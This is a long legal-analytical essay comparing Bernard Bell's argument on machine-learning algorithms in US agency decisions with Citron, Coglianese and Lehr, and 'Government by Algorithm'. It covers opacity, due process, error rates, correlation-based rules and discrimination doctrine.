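# Bernard W. Bell on automated agency decisions, compared with Citron, Coglianese and Lehr, and "Government by Algorithm"

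## Bell's argument and the three works it is compared with

Bernard W. Bell is a professor at Rutgers Law School who writes on administrative law, which governs how US government agencies make rules and decide cases. His essay *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, published in the journal *Dædalus* in summer 2021, examines how machine learning would affect that law. A machine-learning algorithm is a program that finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict or classify new cases, instead of following rules a person wrote. Bell (2021) argues that such algorithms could ease two long-standing problems in bureaucracies: officials who treat similar cases differently, and rules too crude to fit the cases they cover. But he also thinks the technology conflicts with three norms of administrative law, and he expects the conflict to keep agencies from its most ambitious uses for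 now.

### What agencies do, and the two kinds of rule

Bell divides the coercive work of agencies into enforcement, adjudication and rulemaking. Enforcement means watching the people and businesses an agency regulates, spotting violations and pursuing penalties. No agency can watch everyone, so the law has long let agencies choose whom to investigate, and courts generally do not treat the burden of being investigated as a harm. By the time Bell wrote, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock markets, was already using a machine learning system called ARTEMIS to look for repeat insider traders. An official decided whether its output justified a closer look.

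Adjudication is an agency's decision about one person's or company's rights, benefits, licence or liability. Some adjudications resemble trials. To decide whether an employer punished a worker for union activity, an agency must establish what happened, and Bell would want it to use witnesses and documents. Other adjudications are closer to processing. The Social Security Administration decides disability claims in five fixed steps, and at the last step it determines whether the national economy has enough jobs that the claimant could do. An official looks up the claimant's age, education and physical capacity in a grid dating from 1978, which gives a yes or a no. Bell points out that this step is really a prediction, and prediction is what machine learning does best. A fair comparison at this step is between an algorithm and the lookup table it would replace, not between an algorithm and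 a judge who carefully weighs one person's circumstances.

Agencies make general rules through rulemaking, often after publishing a proposal and taking public comments. Bell uses gas pumps to explain the difference between two kinds of rules, guidance rules and legislative rules. A federal statute lets the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, act against deceptive trade practices. Suppose its research convinces the commission that a gas station deceives drivers when it fails to post octane ratings on its pumps. The commission could say so in a guidance rule, which directs officials or advises the public but lacks the force of law. It would then have to prove in court, in each case, that the missing ratings at that station were deceptive. Or it could issue a legislative rule, which has the force of law, so breaking it is itself unlawful. The commission would then need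 to prove only that the ratings were missing, and the owner could not defend the station by arguing that no customer was confused.

The distinction matters for algorithms because an algorithm that officials must follow works much like a rule. People can still argue that the algorithm gets their case wrong under the statute if the agency treats it as guidance, but not if the agency gives it the force of law. Bell doubts, though, whether courts would accept a baffling statistical link even as guidance for deciding individual cases.

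### From inconsistent officials to opaque algorithms

Bell starts from a management problem. Agencies have to keep line-level officials, the employees who decide individual cases or carry out policy, consistent with agency policy and with one another. They train and retrain these officials, set up internal reviews and put policies in writing. None of this works perfectly, partly because staff sometimes resist. Bell repeats Harry Truman's reported remark about what awaited General Eisenhower as president: "Poor Ike–it won't be a bit like the Army."

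Written rules are the obvious remedy because they require every official to do the same thing, and a supervisor can easily see when someone has not. But they produce the wrong result in some cases. In 1960 the Federal Aviation Administration barred anyone who had reached sixty from piloting an airliner, because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded plenty of pilots whose risk was far lower than that of many younger colleagues. Deciding each case on the pilot's medical records would have matched the actual risk more closely. Even a rule that combined age with several health factors would have grounded fewer safe pilots.

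An agency can soften a crude rule by giving officials discretion to depart from it, but that brings back the inconsistency. Machine learning seems to avoid both problems. Bell asks what would happen if rules could take "virtually innumerable factors into account". An algorithm would then weigh each pilot's full medical history and give pilots with identical records the same answer, whichever office handled their cases. He expects such algorithms to make adjudication and enforcement more uniform and to reduce the share of wrong decisions.

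It is easy to accept that automation makes decisions more uniform, but the gain in accuracy is less certain, and Bell gives no figures for it. He argues that a rule that takes account of more circumstances should be wrong for fewer people. That holds only where the data record the circumstances that matter. In an endnote, Bell adds that he is assuming the world does not fundamentally change after the algorithm has learned from it.

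The drawbacks come from two features of the technology, opacity and reliance on nonintuitive correlations, which Bell usually treats together although they are separable. Opacity is the difficulty of explaining in ordinary terms how an algorithm got from its inputs to its result. Even its creator may know every input and output and still be unable to explain fully how one led to the other. Nonintuitive correlations are statistical links that predict well although no one can see why the two things should be connected. Bell's example, taken from earlier legal scholarship, is an algorithm that predicts a shopper's taste in shoes from the fruit the shopper buys for breakfast. Publishing the whole formula would remove the opacity, but the correlation would still be nonintuitive.

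These features strain three norms. Administrative law expects agencies, first, to judge people individually and by criteria they have announced. An algorithm works out its own criteria, which nobody has announced, and it draws its conclusions from how other people with similar attributes fared. A computer expert can say that people with a given combination of attributes generally warrant a certain treatment, Bell writes, but not that this particular person deserves it. (His main authority is *Allentown Mack*, a 1998 Supreme Court decision faulting an agency that applied a different standard from the one it had stated.)

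A second norm requires some rational connection between what a regulation targets and the harm it is meant to prevent. In the breakfast fruit example, a shoe seller doesn't need to know why the correlation holds as long as it sells shoes. But an agency that denied someone a licence because of such a correlation would have to give a reason, and a court would probably not accept "it predicts well."

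The last of the three is openness, which requires that outsiders, including the courts, Congress, the White House and the public, be able to see and review what an agency decides. An opaque algorithm makes this harder for all of them. According to Bell, even the agency's own head cannot tell precisely what policy the algorithm is applying.

Bell concludes only that the tension will constrain agencies' "most ambitious potential uses" of machine learning, "at least for now". He does not define these uses, but his examples make it fairly clear which ones he means. Most of the systems he describes only help a human decision-maker. The Social Security Administration, for instance, had used an algorithm to find disability claims likely to succeed and move them up the queue, while a judge still decided each one. His objections apply when an agency lets the algorithm decide the case, or writes one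 of its correlations into a legislative rule. They apply least to enforcement, because agencies were already free to choose their targets.

The phrase "at least for now" leaves open what would have to change. Bell closes by demanding that agencies make their algorithms "more transparent and intuitive" before the technology makes significant inroads. Better methods of explanation could make algorithms more transparent, but they might do little to make them more intuitive, because a perfectly clear account of an algorithm may only reveal that it relies on an unintuitive factor such as breakfast fruit.

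### The other three works

The oldest of the three works, Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008), is mainly about a different technology, rule-based systems, which apply instructions written in advance by people. Citron examined the software that states and federal agencies were using to award welfare benefits, trace parents who owed child support and screen airline passengers, and she also discussed data-matching and data-mining programs. Her leading example is Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than nine hundred incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One of them led the system to refuse Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Citron argued that the procedures of twentieth-century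 administrative law could no longer protect people against such systems. A programmer who mistranslates a rule into code has in effect made a new rule without public comment, and the program then applies it to thousands of people who may never learn the basis of the decision. She called for new safeguards to restore procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, such as notice and a hearing, before government takes away liberty or property.

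Citron also complained of opacity, but much of what she described arose because systems decided in secret or kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result. People could find Colorado's errors by comparing the code with the statute, and state officials did find and correct many of them under pressure of litigation. A machine-learning algorithm contains no written rule to check in this way. Her evidence therefore shows convincingly how automation can go wrong on a large scale, but not how often machine learning would go wrong or whether her remedies would work on it.

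In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), Coglianese and Lehr asked whether agencies could use machine learning without breaking existing law. Cary Coglianese is a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lehr was a research affiliate of its program on regulation. They examined four areas of legal doctrine: the limits on delegating government power, due process, the ban on discrimination, and the duties to give reasons and disclose information. They concluded that machine learning, properly understood, "can comfortably fit within these conventional legal parameters". They acknowledged that a lawful use of an algorithm might still be a bad idea or need extra safeguards.

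Coglianese and Lehr describe the technology more fully than Bell does. In an older statistical method such as regression, an analyst first writes down an equation relating the inputs to the outcome, then checks how well the data fit. Machine learning doesn't require the analyst to specify that equation. To read handwritten numbers on envelopes, an algorithm goes through labeled examples repeatedly, trying out mathematical descriptions of the shapes and keeping those that lower its error rate. It may become very accurate, but the user cannot really tell which features of a "2" it is relying on. Coglianese and Lehr also stress that its success doesn't show that the inputs cause the outcome. They and Bell agree on the facts that matter, including that the algorithm is a black box, but disagree about the legal consequences.

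The third work, *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), is largely a survey of how federal agencies were using artificial intelligence, chiefly machine learning. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure, commissioned it from a team at Stanford and New York University. The team canvassed 142 federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies, found that 45 per cent had experimented with the technology, and studied seven agencies in depth. They declined to take a categorical position for or against any particular use. Their thesis is that accountability has to be worked out task by task, because disclosure that suits a welfare program could help the targets of an enforcement program evade it. They also expected ordinary administrative law to shape agencies' use of the technology more than the constitutional limits that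 occupied much of the debate.

Bell draws on the two later works throughout. He takes most of his facts about what agencies do from "Government by Algorithm", along with some of his worries, such as the advantage wealthy firms would have in exploiting a published algorithm. He cites Coglianese and Lehr on the black box, and for the view that machine learning has a limited role in rulemaking because making a rule involves value judgments and claims about cause and effect. In two endnotes he disagrees with them outright, over whether courts would accept a rule built on an unexplained correlation and whether a finely tuned algorithm could lawfully use traits such as race. He does not cite Citron, so any agreement or disagreement between them has to be inferred from the two texts.

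### Reception

The clearest published response to Bell's essay is Mark Tushnet's *Introduction* (2021) to the same issue of *Dædalus*, which was devoted to the future of the administrative state. Tushnet, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, sorts the possible futures into deconstructing that state, tweaking it and reconstructing it. He places Bell's essay in the last group, together with one by Coglianese, as a source of "some hints of possibilities" for a reconstructed government, and says in an endnote that he lacks expertise on the subject.

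Tushnet's introduction pairs Bell with Coglianese without discussing their disagreement, so someone who read only the introduction could mistake Bell for an advocate of automation. Coglianese's contribution was much more hopeful than Bell's. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, says that a highly automated state might readily meet the long-standing principles of administrative law, and might even serve expertise and democratic accountability better than the present one. Coglianese's own reservation, Penn Law reported, was that automated government might show less empathy.

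Beyond that, a search turns up little later discussion of the essay and little else by Bell on artificial intelligence. His author page (*Bernard W. Bell*) at The Regulatory Review, an online journal of regulation, lists three essays, on the disclosure of agencies' legal materials, litigation over appointing and removing officials, and the independence of agencies. At least one of his questions is still being discussed. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether an algorithm that binds the officials deciding unemployment claims could count as guidance, or whether the agency would have to issue it as a legislative rule after public comment. Haim calls the factors that would decide this "currently unclear".

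## Judging individuals by announced standards

Citron's work is most useful on the first norm, that agencies should judge people individually and by criteria they have announced. Her 2008 article describes agencies that announced one set of rules and then applied another, often without noticing.

### How policy changes on its way into code

In the rule-based systems Citron studied, programmers turn written policy into tables of conditions, and separate software applies the tables to each person's facts. Citron gives several reasons why this translation may change the policy. Computer languages have smaller vocabularies than human ones. The programmers usually know little about welfare law, and governments often hire the same designers for many different programs. Programmers also prefer questions with yes-or-no answers, which benefits law often lacks. For example, federal law at the time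 limited unemployed adults without children to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which in turn referred to more. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions.

Citron treats such a mistranslation as a new rule made without public comment, regardless of intent, because courts look at what an agency does. She cites a case in which a federal appeals court found that the Federal Communications Commission had in effect adopted a rule by following a mere policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases. A computer that applies a distorted policy to everyone follows it more consistently than the commission did.

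Colorado is the worst case in her article. The state tested its new benefits system in a few counties for only twenty days before extending it statewide. The system then made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and miscalculations, many because its rules were miscoded. The error rate for food stamp decisions rose from about 2.93 percent before the launch to 7.42 percent a year later, when the national rate was 5.48 percent. State auditors found at least one error in 72 percent of the food stamp applications they sampled, though evidently most of those errors did not change the outcome. One family received 71 conflicting notices about its Medicaid in six months. Staff learned to enter fictitious data to get around the faults, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds.

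Citron uses an imagined applicant to explain why people could not easily challenge automated decisions. A sixty-year-old woman on food stamps loses her apartment, spends two weeks at her sister's and then lives on the street. Federal law counts her as homeless because a stay of up to ninety days in someone else's home does not disqualify her, and this status may entitle her to more food stamps. The computer classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have excluded anyone who stayed with relatives. The result may also have depended on whether she was a "beggar", a question caseworkers had to answer in the real system although no federal or state policy called for it. She cannot tell which of these happened, so she doesn't know whether to dispute the facts or the rule.

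To address this problem, Citron wanted every automated system to keep an audit trail recording the facts behind each decision, who entered them, and which rule the computer applied at each small step. She also worried about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. Because officials who conduct hearings are likely to have this bias, she proposed training them about it and requiring them to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

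Citron also proposed safeguards that would come before any individual case. Vendors would publish their source code. Agencies would test each system before launch and whenever policy changed, using invented cases with known right answers, designed by independent policy experts. Review boards would let the public comment on a system's design. She also suggested that agencies might refrain from automating guidance rules, because the public has had no chance to comment on them. She thought a person should decide when the law says that an official "may" do something, or lets people plead extenuating circumstances that software cannot anticipate.

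### Allentown Mack and the hidden standard

Bell raises a similar worry through a labor case, *Allentown Mack v. NLRB* (1998). A company had refused to bargain with a union, claiming a "reasonable doubt" that most of its workers still supported the union. The National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles disputes between employers and unions, had announced reasonable doubt as the test, but in practice it required employers to prove that the union had lost its majority, which is much harder. The Supreme Court held that this mismatch violated basic principles of adjudication. It added, in a passage Bell quotes in an endnote, that "consistent repetition" of such a breach could hardly fix it.

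Consistency is a large part of what agencies hope to gain from automation. Bell thinks a machine-learning algorithm, like the board, applies its own standard consistently but "sub rosa", or in secret.

Neither Citron nor Bell draws the comparison, but both worry about hidden rules. Citron relies on procedural due process and the duty to take public comments, while Bell relies on *Allentown Mack*. Bell does not discuss due process doctrine, so his argument does not require showing that someone lost liberty or property. The hidden rules also differ, since Colorado's were at least written down in the code.

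A possible reply to Bell comes from Coglianese and Lehr's discussion of a different doctrine, which concerns whether agencies may delegate power to machines. They compare an algorithm to a thermometer that officials use to decide how cold to store fish. The thermometer does not set the standard. An agency could likewise say that its standard is still whether the claimant can work, and that the algorithm only estimates who meets it.

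Whether this reply succeeds probably depends on what the agency trained the algorithm to predict. An algorithm trained on past rulings learns how officials ruled, including any standard they applied without announcing it. If the labor board had trained one on its decisions before 1998, the algorithm would presumably have learned to require proof. Bell's analogy seems right for systems trained in that way.

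Bell is less convincing when contrasting machine learning with earlier computers, which the essay says human beings "fully controlled". People wrote every rule in Colorado's system, yet the officials in charge did not know which rules it was applying. They took about two years to remove the one that wrongly denied Medicaid to cancer patients, even after newspapers had reported the problem. Older software still differs from machine learning, since someone could eventually read the faulty rule and replace it, but the officials did not fully control it.

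Citron and Bell also disagree about discretion. Citron expected automation to make policy cruder, because simple rules are easier to code. She cites an account from Massachusetts of computer specialists talking officials out of benefits policies that would have been expensive to automate. Bell hopes for rules detailed enough to replace much of the discretion officials now use. Differences in technology explain much of this disagreement. A programmer has to code each extra exception, while a learned algorithm can take in many more factors without anyone writing a rule for each. But Bell also says that officials need discretion for circumstances that nobody foresaw when drafting the rule, or that nobody can quantify. Adding more factors does little for those cases, and Citron's advice to leave them to a person still looks sound.

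### An audit trail without a written rule

Citron designed the audit trail for systems that have rules to record, so one can only infer how well it would work for machine learning. A log of the inputs should still let a claimant see that someone had entered the wrong age or attached another person's medical file. But the trail would lack the rule applied at each step, and might instead contain a long calculation using thousands of learned numbers. An agency could record all of those numbers without helping the claimant understand the decision.

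Agencies would then have to rely more on testing. The invented cases that Citron recommended do not require a readable rule. An agency could run the homeless woman's case twice, with and without the two weeks at her sister's, and see whether the answer changed. Citron later moved in this direction. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) wanted regulators to be able to test predictive scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and wanted individuals to have a meaningful chance to challenge decisions based on scores that had miscategorized them. Tests are better suited to the first aim than the second. They can uncover a kind of case that an algorithm handles badly, but a person at a hearing still has to show that the algorithm was wrong about them.

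### Due process and the error rate

Coglianese and Lehr treat fairness to individuals largely as a question of how often a procedure errs. They start from two Supreme Court cases. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it let the government end Social Security disability benefits after a paper review, with no hearing beforehand.

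In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court also set out three factors for courts to weigh when deciding what procedure is due. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure, and how far additional safeguards would reduce that risk. The third is the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

Using an algorithm does not change what the person stands to lose, and in a large program it could save the government a great deal of money. According to Coglianese and Lehr, the risk of error is therefore likely to be decisive. They think machine learning has an advantage here, because an agency can run an algorithm on test cases and count its mistakes before using it on anyone.

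In *Mathews*, the Court accepted a 3.3 percent risk of error, measured by reversals on appeal. A later court accepted 4.4 percent. Courts have objected to rates of 50 percent and above, but Coglianese and Lehr find little agreement about rates between these extremes. One court called 18.96 percent a slight risk, while another treated 11.67 percent as high. They conclude that an algorithm with an error rate below 5 percent should generally be acceptable without a hearing before the benefits stop.

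They are open about the weakness of the yardstick. Some people who wrongly lose benefits never appeal, and in *Mathews* others got theirs back by sending in new evidence, so neither group appears among the reversals. The true error rate was presumably higher than 3.3 percent. Citron's figures give a rough idea of how demanding a 5 percent line would be. Colorado's food stamp decisions would have passed before automation and failed after it, but the national average of 5.48 percent would have failed as well. (Those figures are not reversal rates, so the comparison is loose.)

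Coglianese and Lehr also allow an exception to their favorable conclusion, which is that *Goldberg* might still rule out machine learning for state welfare benefits. Courts have required *Goldberg* hearings before a state ends someone's Medicaid, as Citron notes, so the conclusion may not apply to much of what went wrong in Colorado.

Suppose, though, that an algorithm ends benefits for 100,000 people and is wrong about 3.3 percent of them. Then 3,300 people have lost money they were entitled to, and nobody can tell from the error rate who they are. The same would be true if human officials erred as often, but an official can be made to give a reason in each case, and the claimant can challenge it.

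A single overall error rate can also hide whom the errors harm. If an algorithm reviews 100,000 recipients, ends benefits for 10,000 and gets 3,300 cases wrong, its overall error rate is 3.3 percent. But if 2,200 of those errors are benefits wrongly ended and the rest are benefits wrongly continued, 22 percent of the terminations are wrong. Coglianese and Lehr note in a footnote that an agency can often set the balance between the two kinds of error, and could deliberately set it to disfavor claimants. A court would need to see both the overall error rate and the error rate among terminations.

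Coglianese and Lehr see a more serious difficulty in cross-examination. They concede that it will seldom be clear why an algorithm made a particular prediction, or what evidence would correct it. Few claimants could investigate the data and the method, and most lawyers and hearing officers could not do it for them. They propose bringing in neutral statistical experts or, more likely, having experts examine the algorithm during a rulemaking before the agency uses it.

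Citron had already made an argument that supports this kind of early review. A court applying *Mathews* to one person's claim would probably refuse to pay for an expert to examine a program in detail, because the cost would exceed what that person had at stake. But once the expert finds a fault and a programmer fixes it, every later case benefits at almost no cost, and she thought courts should count those benefits. The argument is strong for rule-based systems, since correcting Colorado's cancer rule helped every patient it covered. It is probably weaker for machine learning. Some of an algorithm's mistakes come from bad data that an agency can fix once for everybody, but others happen because people do not fit the general pattern, and no single repair will correct those.

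### Agencies that did not know

An agency can defend an error rate only if it has measured one. Calo and Citron (2020), in *The Automated Administrative State*, describe agencies that were far from able to do this. In 2016 Arkansas stopped sending nurses to assess how much home care disabled residents needed and had a software company build an algorithm to decide instead. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had "no foot problems". Severely disabled people went for hours without food, medicine or help to use the toilet. Officials admitted in court that they did not know how the system worked, had missed errors that the plaintiffs found, and often lacked the expertise to find them. A court barred the agency from using the algorithm. Idaho's health agency commissioned its own budget tool, which also cut disabled people's care hours drastically and without meaningful explanation, and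 was also challenged in court.

In 2008, Citron asked how to restore the protections that people lose when a computer takes over an official's job. In a later article, she and Calo draw a broader conclusion, questioning whether agencies that automate in this way still deserve their powers. The usual justification for letting Congress hand power to agencies is that they have expertise and can respond flexibly to a complicated world. An agency that buys its decisions from a vendor and cannot explain them has given up both its expertise and its flexibility. Calo and Citron suggest in a footnote that Congress might as well hire the software company directly.

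This goes further than anything Bell argues, though Calo and Citron would still keep agencies and allow the technology. They want agencies to choose tools that add to their expertise, and they think artificial intelligence could improve planning. Their evidence comes largely from systems that ended up in court, so it cannot show how common such failures are. But it is a reason not to assume that an agency will have checked its algorithm in the way that Coglianese and Lehr require.

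### Predictions and past facts

Even a carefully measured error rate may be the wrong kind of evidence for some decisions. Bell distinguishes predictions from findings about what has already happened, and illustrates the difference with a screensaver that is blue 90 percent of the time. That figure is enough to guess its color tomorrow. But if someone was looking at the screen at 9:33 yesterday evening, it would be odd to rely on the figure instead of asking that witness whether it was blue. Bell says a general rule can never show when it is wrong in a particular situation.

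The labor example is more realistic. An employee says that a manager made a threat about union activity, and the manager denies it. An algorithm might show how such disputes usually end, but that isn't evidence of what this manager said. Bell thinks current algorithms are unlikely to help much in resolving such a dispute. An error rate of 3.3 percent would not answer the objection, because the agency would still be judging this employer by what other employers had done.

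Bell's screensaver example supports him less than it first appears to. If a witness who names the color correctly four times in five says the screen was not blue, it was probably still blue. Over 100 evenings, the screen would be blue on 90, and the witness would mistakenly say "not blue" on 18 of them. On the other 10 evenings, the witness would correctly say "not blue" 8 times. Only 8 of the 26 "not blue" reports would therefore be right. The example shows that an agency should not ignore the witness, but it does not show that the general 90 percent figure is useless once there is a witness.

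Bell is closer to Coglianese and Lehr here than their conclusions suggest. Coglianese and Lehr expect agencies to often use machine learning to forecast risks that nobody can prove directly, such as whether a pipeline will fail. If a regulator orders a shutdown because of such a forecast, the operator may not be able to show with physical evidence that the pipeline is safe, and so would have to challenge the algorithm. Bell accepts that we have only predictions about the future. For the last step of a disability claim, comparing error rates is a reasonable way to choose between the existing grid and an algorithm.

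Many benefit decisions contain both kinds of question, however. A disability claim involves a forecast about jobs, but it also depends on the claimant's age and schooling, which are matters of record. In Citron's example, the woman's claim depended on where she had been sleeping and for how long, which an official could have checked by asking her sister, without any forecast.

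## Whether a correlation can justify a rule

Writing a statistical pattern into a rule that binds everyone is different from using it to decide one person's claim, and Bell says outright that Coglianese and Lehr are wrong about such rules. He does accept their view that machine learning cannot supply the value judgments or causal claims that rulemaking needs.

Coglianese and Lehr also note that past data come from a world without the proposed rule, so they may reveal little about how people would behave under it. Simulation might help. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration could build a model in which simulated employers learn to maximize their profits under several possible rules. The program would then pick the rule whose results best met a goal set by officials. But people would still have to write the candidate rules and understand the real workplace well enough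 to simulate it. Coglianese and Lehr think such simulation is realistic for infections spreading through a hospital, and less so for complex financial products.

A rule chosen this way would look ordinary. It might require guards on a machine, and anyone could see how guards prevent injuries. Bell worries about a different case, in which the correlation itself becomes the rule.

### The truck-driver rule

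Bell imagines an algorithm that finds a correlation between accidents among long-haul truck drivers and their credit scores, certain genomic markers and a family history of alcohol abuse. The agency puts the correlation into a grid and uses it to grant or withdraw licences. The grid is nonintuitive but not opaque, since the agency could publish it on a single page.

Bell gives no figures, but an invented example shows what such a rule might do even if the correlation were strong. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 drivers will someday have a serious accident. The grid excludes 10,000 drivers, including 1,000 of those 2,000. One in ten of the excluded drivers would have had a serious accident, compared with one in ninety of the others, so the grid is a good predictor. Yet 9,000 of the 10,000 people who lost their licences would never have had a serious accident.

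Many ordinary rules have the same defect. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded pilots at sixty, though most of them would presumably not have had a heart attack in the air, and a federal appeals court refused to block that rule. Bell accepts that all rules are imperfect, but he objects that nobody could tell the 9,000 drivers why their credit scores or genes should matter. He expects courts to demand either an intuitive link or a causal one, and to strike the rule down if there is neither. He would therefore accept a strange-looking link if the agency could show that it was causal.

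A practical reason to insist on causes is that a rule based only on a correlation may not work. Perhaps drivers in debt have low credit scores and also work longer hours because they need the money, and tiredness causes the accidents. If the agency bars drivers with low scores, trucking companies may give the extra hours to others, who will then get tired too. Accidents might hardly fall, even though the correlation was real. A limit on hours would probably work better, and nobody would lose a licence. Coglianese and Lehr's warning about data from a world without the rule supports Bell here.

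Bell also argues that government should reward or punish conduct, not accidents of birth or irrelevant traits. That is too broad, since it would rule out age limits for pilots. Some of his three factors are easier to connect to accidents than others. Most people could guess why a family history of alcohol abuse might go with accidents, though an agency worried about drinking could test the drivers. His stronger point is that drivers who wanted a licence would work on their credit scores instead of their driving. If enough of them succeeded, the scores would predict accidents less well, which would gradually weaken the evidence for the rule.

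His last objection is about public comment. The agency could tell every critic that its process was sound and the correlation was valid. Commenters would then have to discover the real cause themselves or prove that the correlation was a coincidence by ruling out every possible reason for it.

### Whether disclosure is enough

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute governing federal agencies, lets courts set aside agency action that is "arbitrary and capricious", so in practice an agency must reasonably explain what it does. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency could satisfy this test by disclosing the quantity its algorithm tries to maximize or minimize (the objective function), the method the algorithm uses to do so, and the input variables. In their view, the agency would not have to explain in intuitive terms how the inputs led to the result. Courts usually defer to agencies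 on complicated models, and Coglianese and Lehr expect this to continue.

They rely on *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had assumed, when licensing power plants, that radioactive waste in permanent storage would not affect the environment. The Supreme Court upheld this, saying that courts should generally be "at [their] most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. But the commission could explain why it expected the waste to stay in place, sealed in salt deep underground. The Court's deference to that uncertain causal account does not imply that a court would defer to an agency that had none.

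*State Farm* (1983), which set out the usual test, is even less helpful to Coglianese and Lehr. (The Court decided *Baltimore Gas* eighteen days before it, not a year after, as they have it.) The government had required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts, then withdrew the requirement because manufacturers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court held the withdrawal arbitrary, largely because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. It required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". Coglianese and Lehr could answer that the excluded truck drivers' high accident rate provides the connection. But if a commenter proposed limiting drivers' hours instead, an agency that did not know why low credit scores correlate with accidents could not say which measure would work better.

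The disagreement is narrower than Bell's endnote suggests. On the page he cites, 1202, Coglianese and Lehr are discussing the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. They apply rational-basis review, a lenient test that requires only that a measure be rationally related to a legitimate aim, and argue that an algorithm's objective function is enough to show the relation. They discuss arbitrary-and-capricious review on pages 1207 to 1209. Bell is aware that the two tests differ, since in another endnote he cites the *State Farm* footnote in which the Court refused to equate them. The truck-driver rule could pass rational-basis review and still be arbitrary and capricious, in which case Bell's prediction and the passage he disputes would both be right.

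Coglianese and Lehr also concede much of what Bell needs. They say that analysts cannot conclude from machine learning that an agency should regulate X to reduce Y, an inference much like the one behind the truck-driver rule. In footnote 107, they consider a rule stating only that a continuously updated algorithm will set the requirements. Such a rule would probably avoid a new rulemaking at every update, but they think it "might be legally problematic" because agencies must give reasons and be transparent. Bell also expects "judicial discomfort" with rules that change like this.

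They still disagree about decisions that use such correlations without writing them into a rule. Coglianese and Lehr imagine the Federal Aviation Administration licensing pilots through an automated forecast of each applicant's safety, perhaps using hundreds of variables. If the forecast depended on credit scores, it would do to pilots what Bell's grid does to truck drivers, and it would be harder to notice. Disclosing the goal, method and inputs seems too little when someone's livelihood is at stake. It may be enough for the traffic signals of Los Angeles, their one real example of a rule made by machine, because the signals do not single anyone out, even though no official can really explain why a particular light turned red when it did.

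### The Supreme Court since 2021

Three later decisions bear on how courts would treat the truck-driver rule. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to temporarily block an air-pollution plan. The Environmental Protection Agency had worked out the plan's requirements for 23 states together. As the majority read the record, commenters had asked whether the requirements would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the agency had probably not given a reasoned answer. The commenters did not have to prove that the plan would fail with fewer states.

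This suggests that Bell's worry about public comment is somewhat overstated. An agency may have to respond to a commenter who asks why credit scores predict accidents and suggests another explanation. It also weakens the position of an agency whose only response is that the algorithm did well on test data.

*Seven County* (2025) is more favorable to Coglianese and Lehr. The Court upheld a federal board's environmental review of a planned railway in Utah, told lower courts to defer substantially to agencies in such cases, and cited *Baltimore Gas* on predictive and scientific judgments. However, the statute in that case requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not dictate what they then decide, so it is unclear how far the ruling would help an agency that wanted to bar people from an occupation.

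*Loper Bright* (2024) is the most famous of the three but probably matters least here. It ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes, but not to their technical predictions. It could still affect the truck-driver rule. If a statute let the agency exclude "unfit" drivers, a court would now decide for itself whether a poor credit score can make someone unfit.

### Race and sex among many variables

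Bell's other explicit disagreement is over whether an algorithm may consider race or sex. When government classifies people by race, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a measure narrowly tailored to it. The test for classifications by sex is somewhat less demanding, but it also forbids "overbroad generalizations" about men and women.

Coglianese and Lehr argue that machine learning could avoid this problem. A checklist that adds the same number of points for every woman treats women as a group. An algorithm would instead compare a woman with other women of similar age and education who live in the same area, pay similar taxes and drive a similar car. They also argue that in the cases where courts applied strict scrutiny, race consistently helped or hurt the members of a racial group, or at least sorted them all in the same way, whereas in an algorithm the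 effect of race would vary from person to person. They conclude that courts would seldom regard the result as a racial classification, though they admit that some judges might be inclined to.

Bell is "far more skeptical". He thinks, for example, that life expectancy tables using race would be unconstitutional however many other variables an algorithm added. He cites no case for this.

The closest case is probably *Los Angeles v. Manhart* (1978). The city's water and power department made women pay nearly 15 percent more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court held this unlawful. The generalization was true, but many women do not outlive the average man, and the Court saw no reason to charge them as if they would. It also observed that actuaries could find differences in life expectancy between races, and that the law would not allow lower take-home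 pay on that basis. This is very near Bell's example. But the Court was applying an employment discrimination statute, not the Constitution, and it noted that the department had apparently considered only sex. Coglianese and Lehr could argue that a table with fifty variables is a different case.

*SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) is harder for Coglianese and Lehr to answer. Harvard and the University of North Carolina considered race along with grades, essays and many other factors, and the Supreme Court held both admissions programs unlawful. It said that race may never count against an applicant or operate as a stereotype. Coglianese and Lehr answered earlier admissions cases by pointing out that race always pushed in the same direction, and they could say the same of Harvard.

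The direction probably does not matter so much. In a licensing algorithm, being a woman might raise the predicted risk for drivers under thirty and lower it for drivers over fifty, so that sex makes no difference on average. A woman of 25 could then be refused a licence that a man with an identical record receives, and the benefit to older women would not make this any fairer to her. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lehr themselves describe a case about prisons that assigned cellmates by race. The Supreme Court required strict scrutiny even though the practice burdened no race more than another.

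They also say nobody could determine what effect race had inside a black box. That seems too pessimistic, since an expert could rerun the same case with only the race changed.

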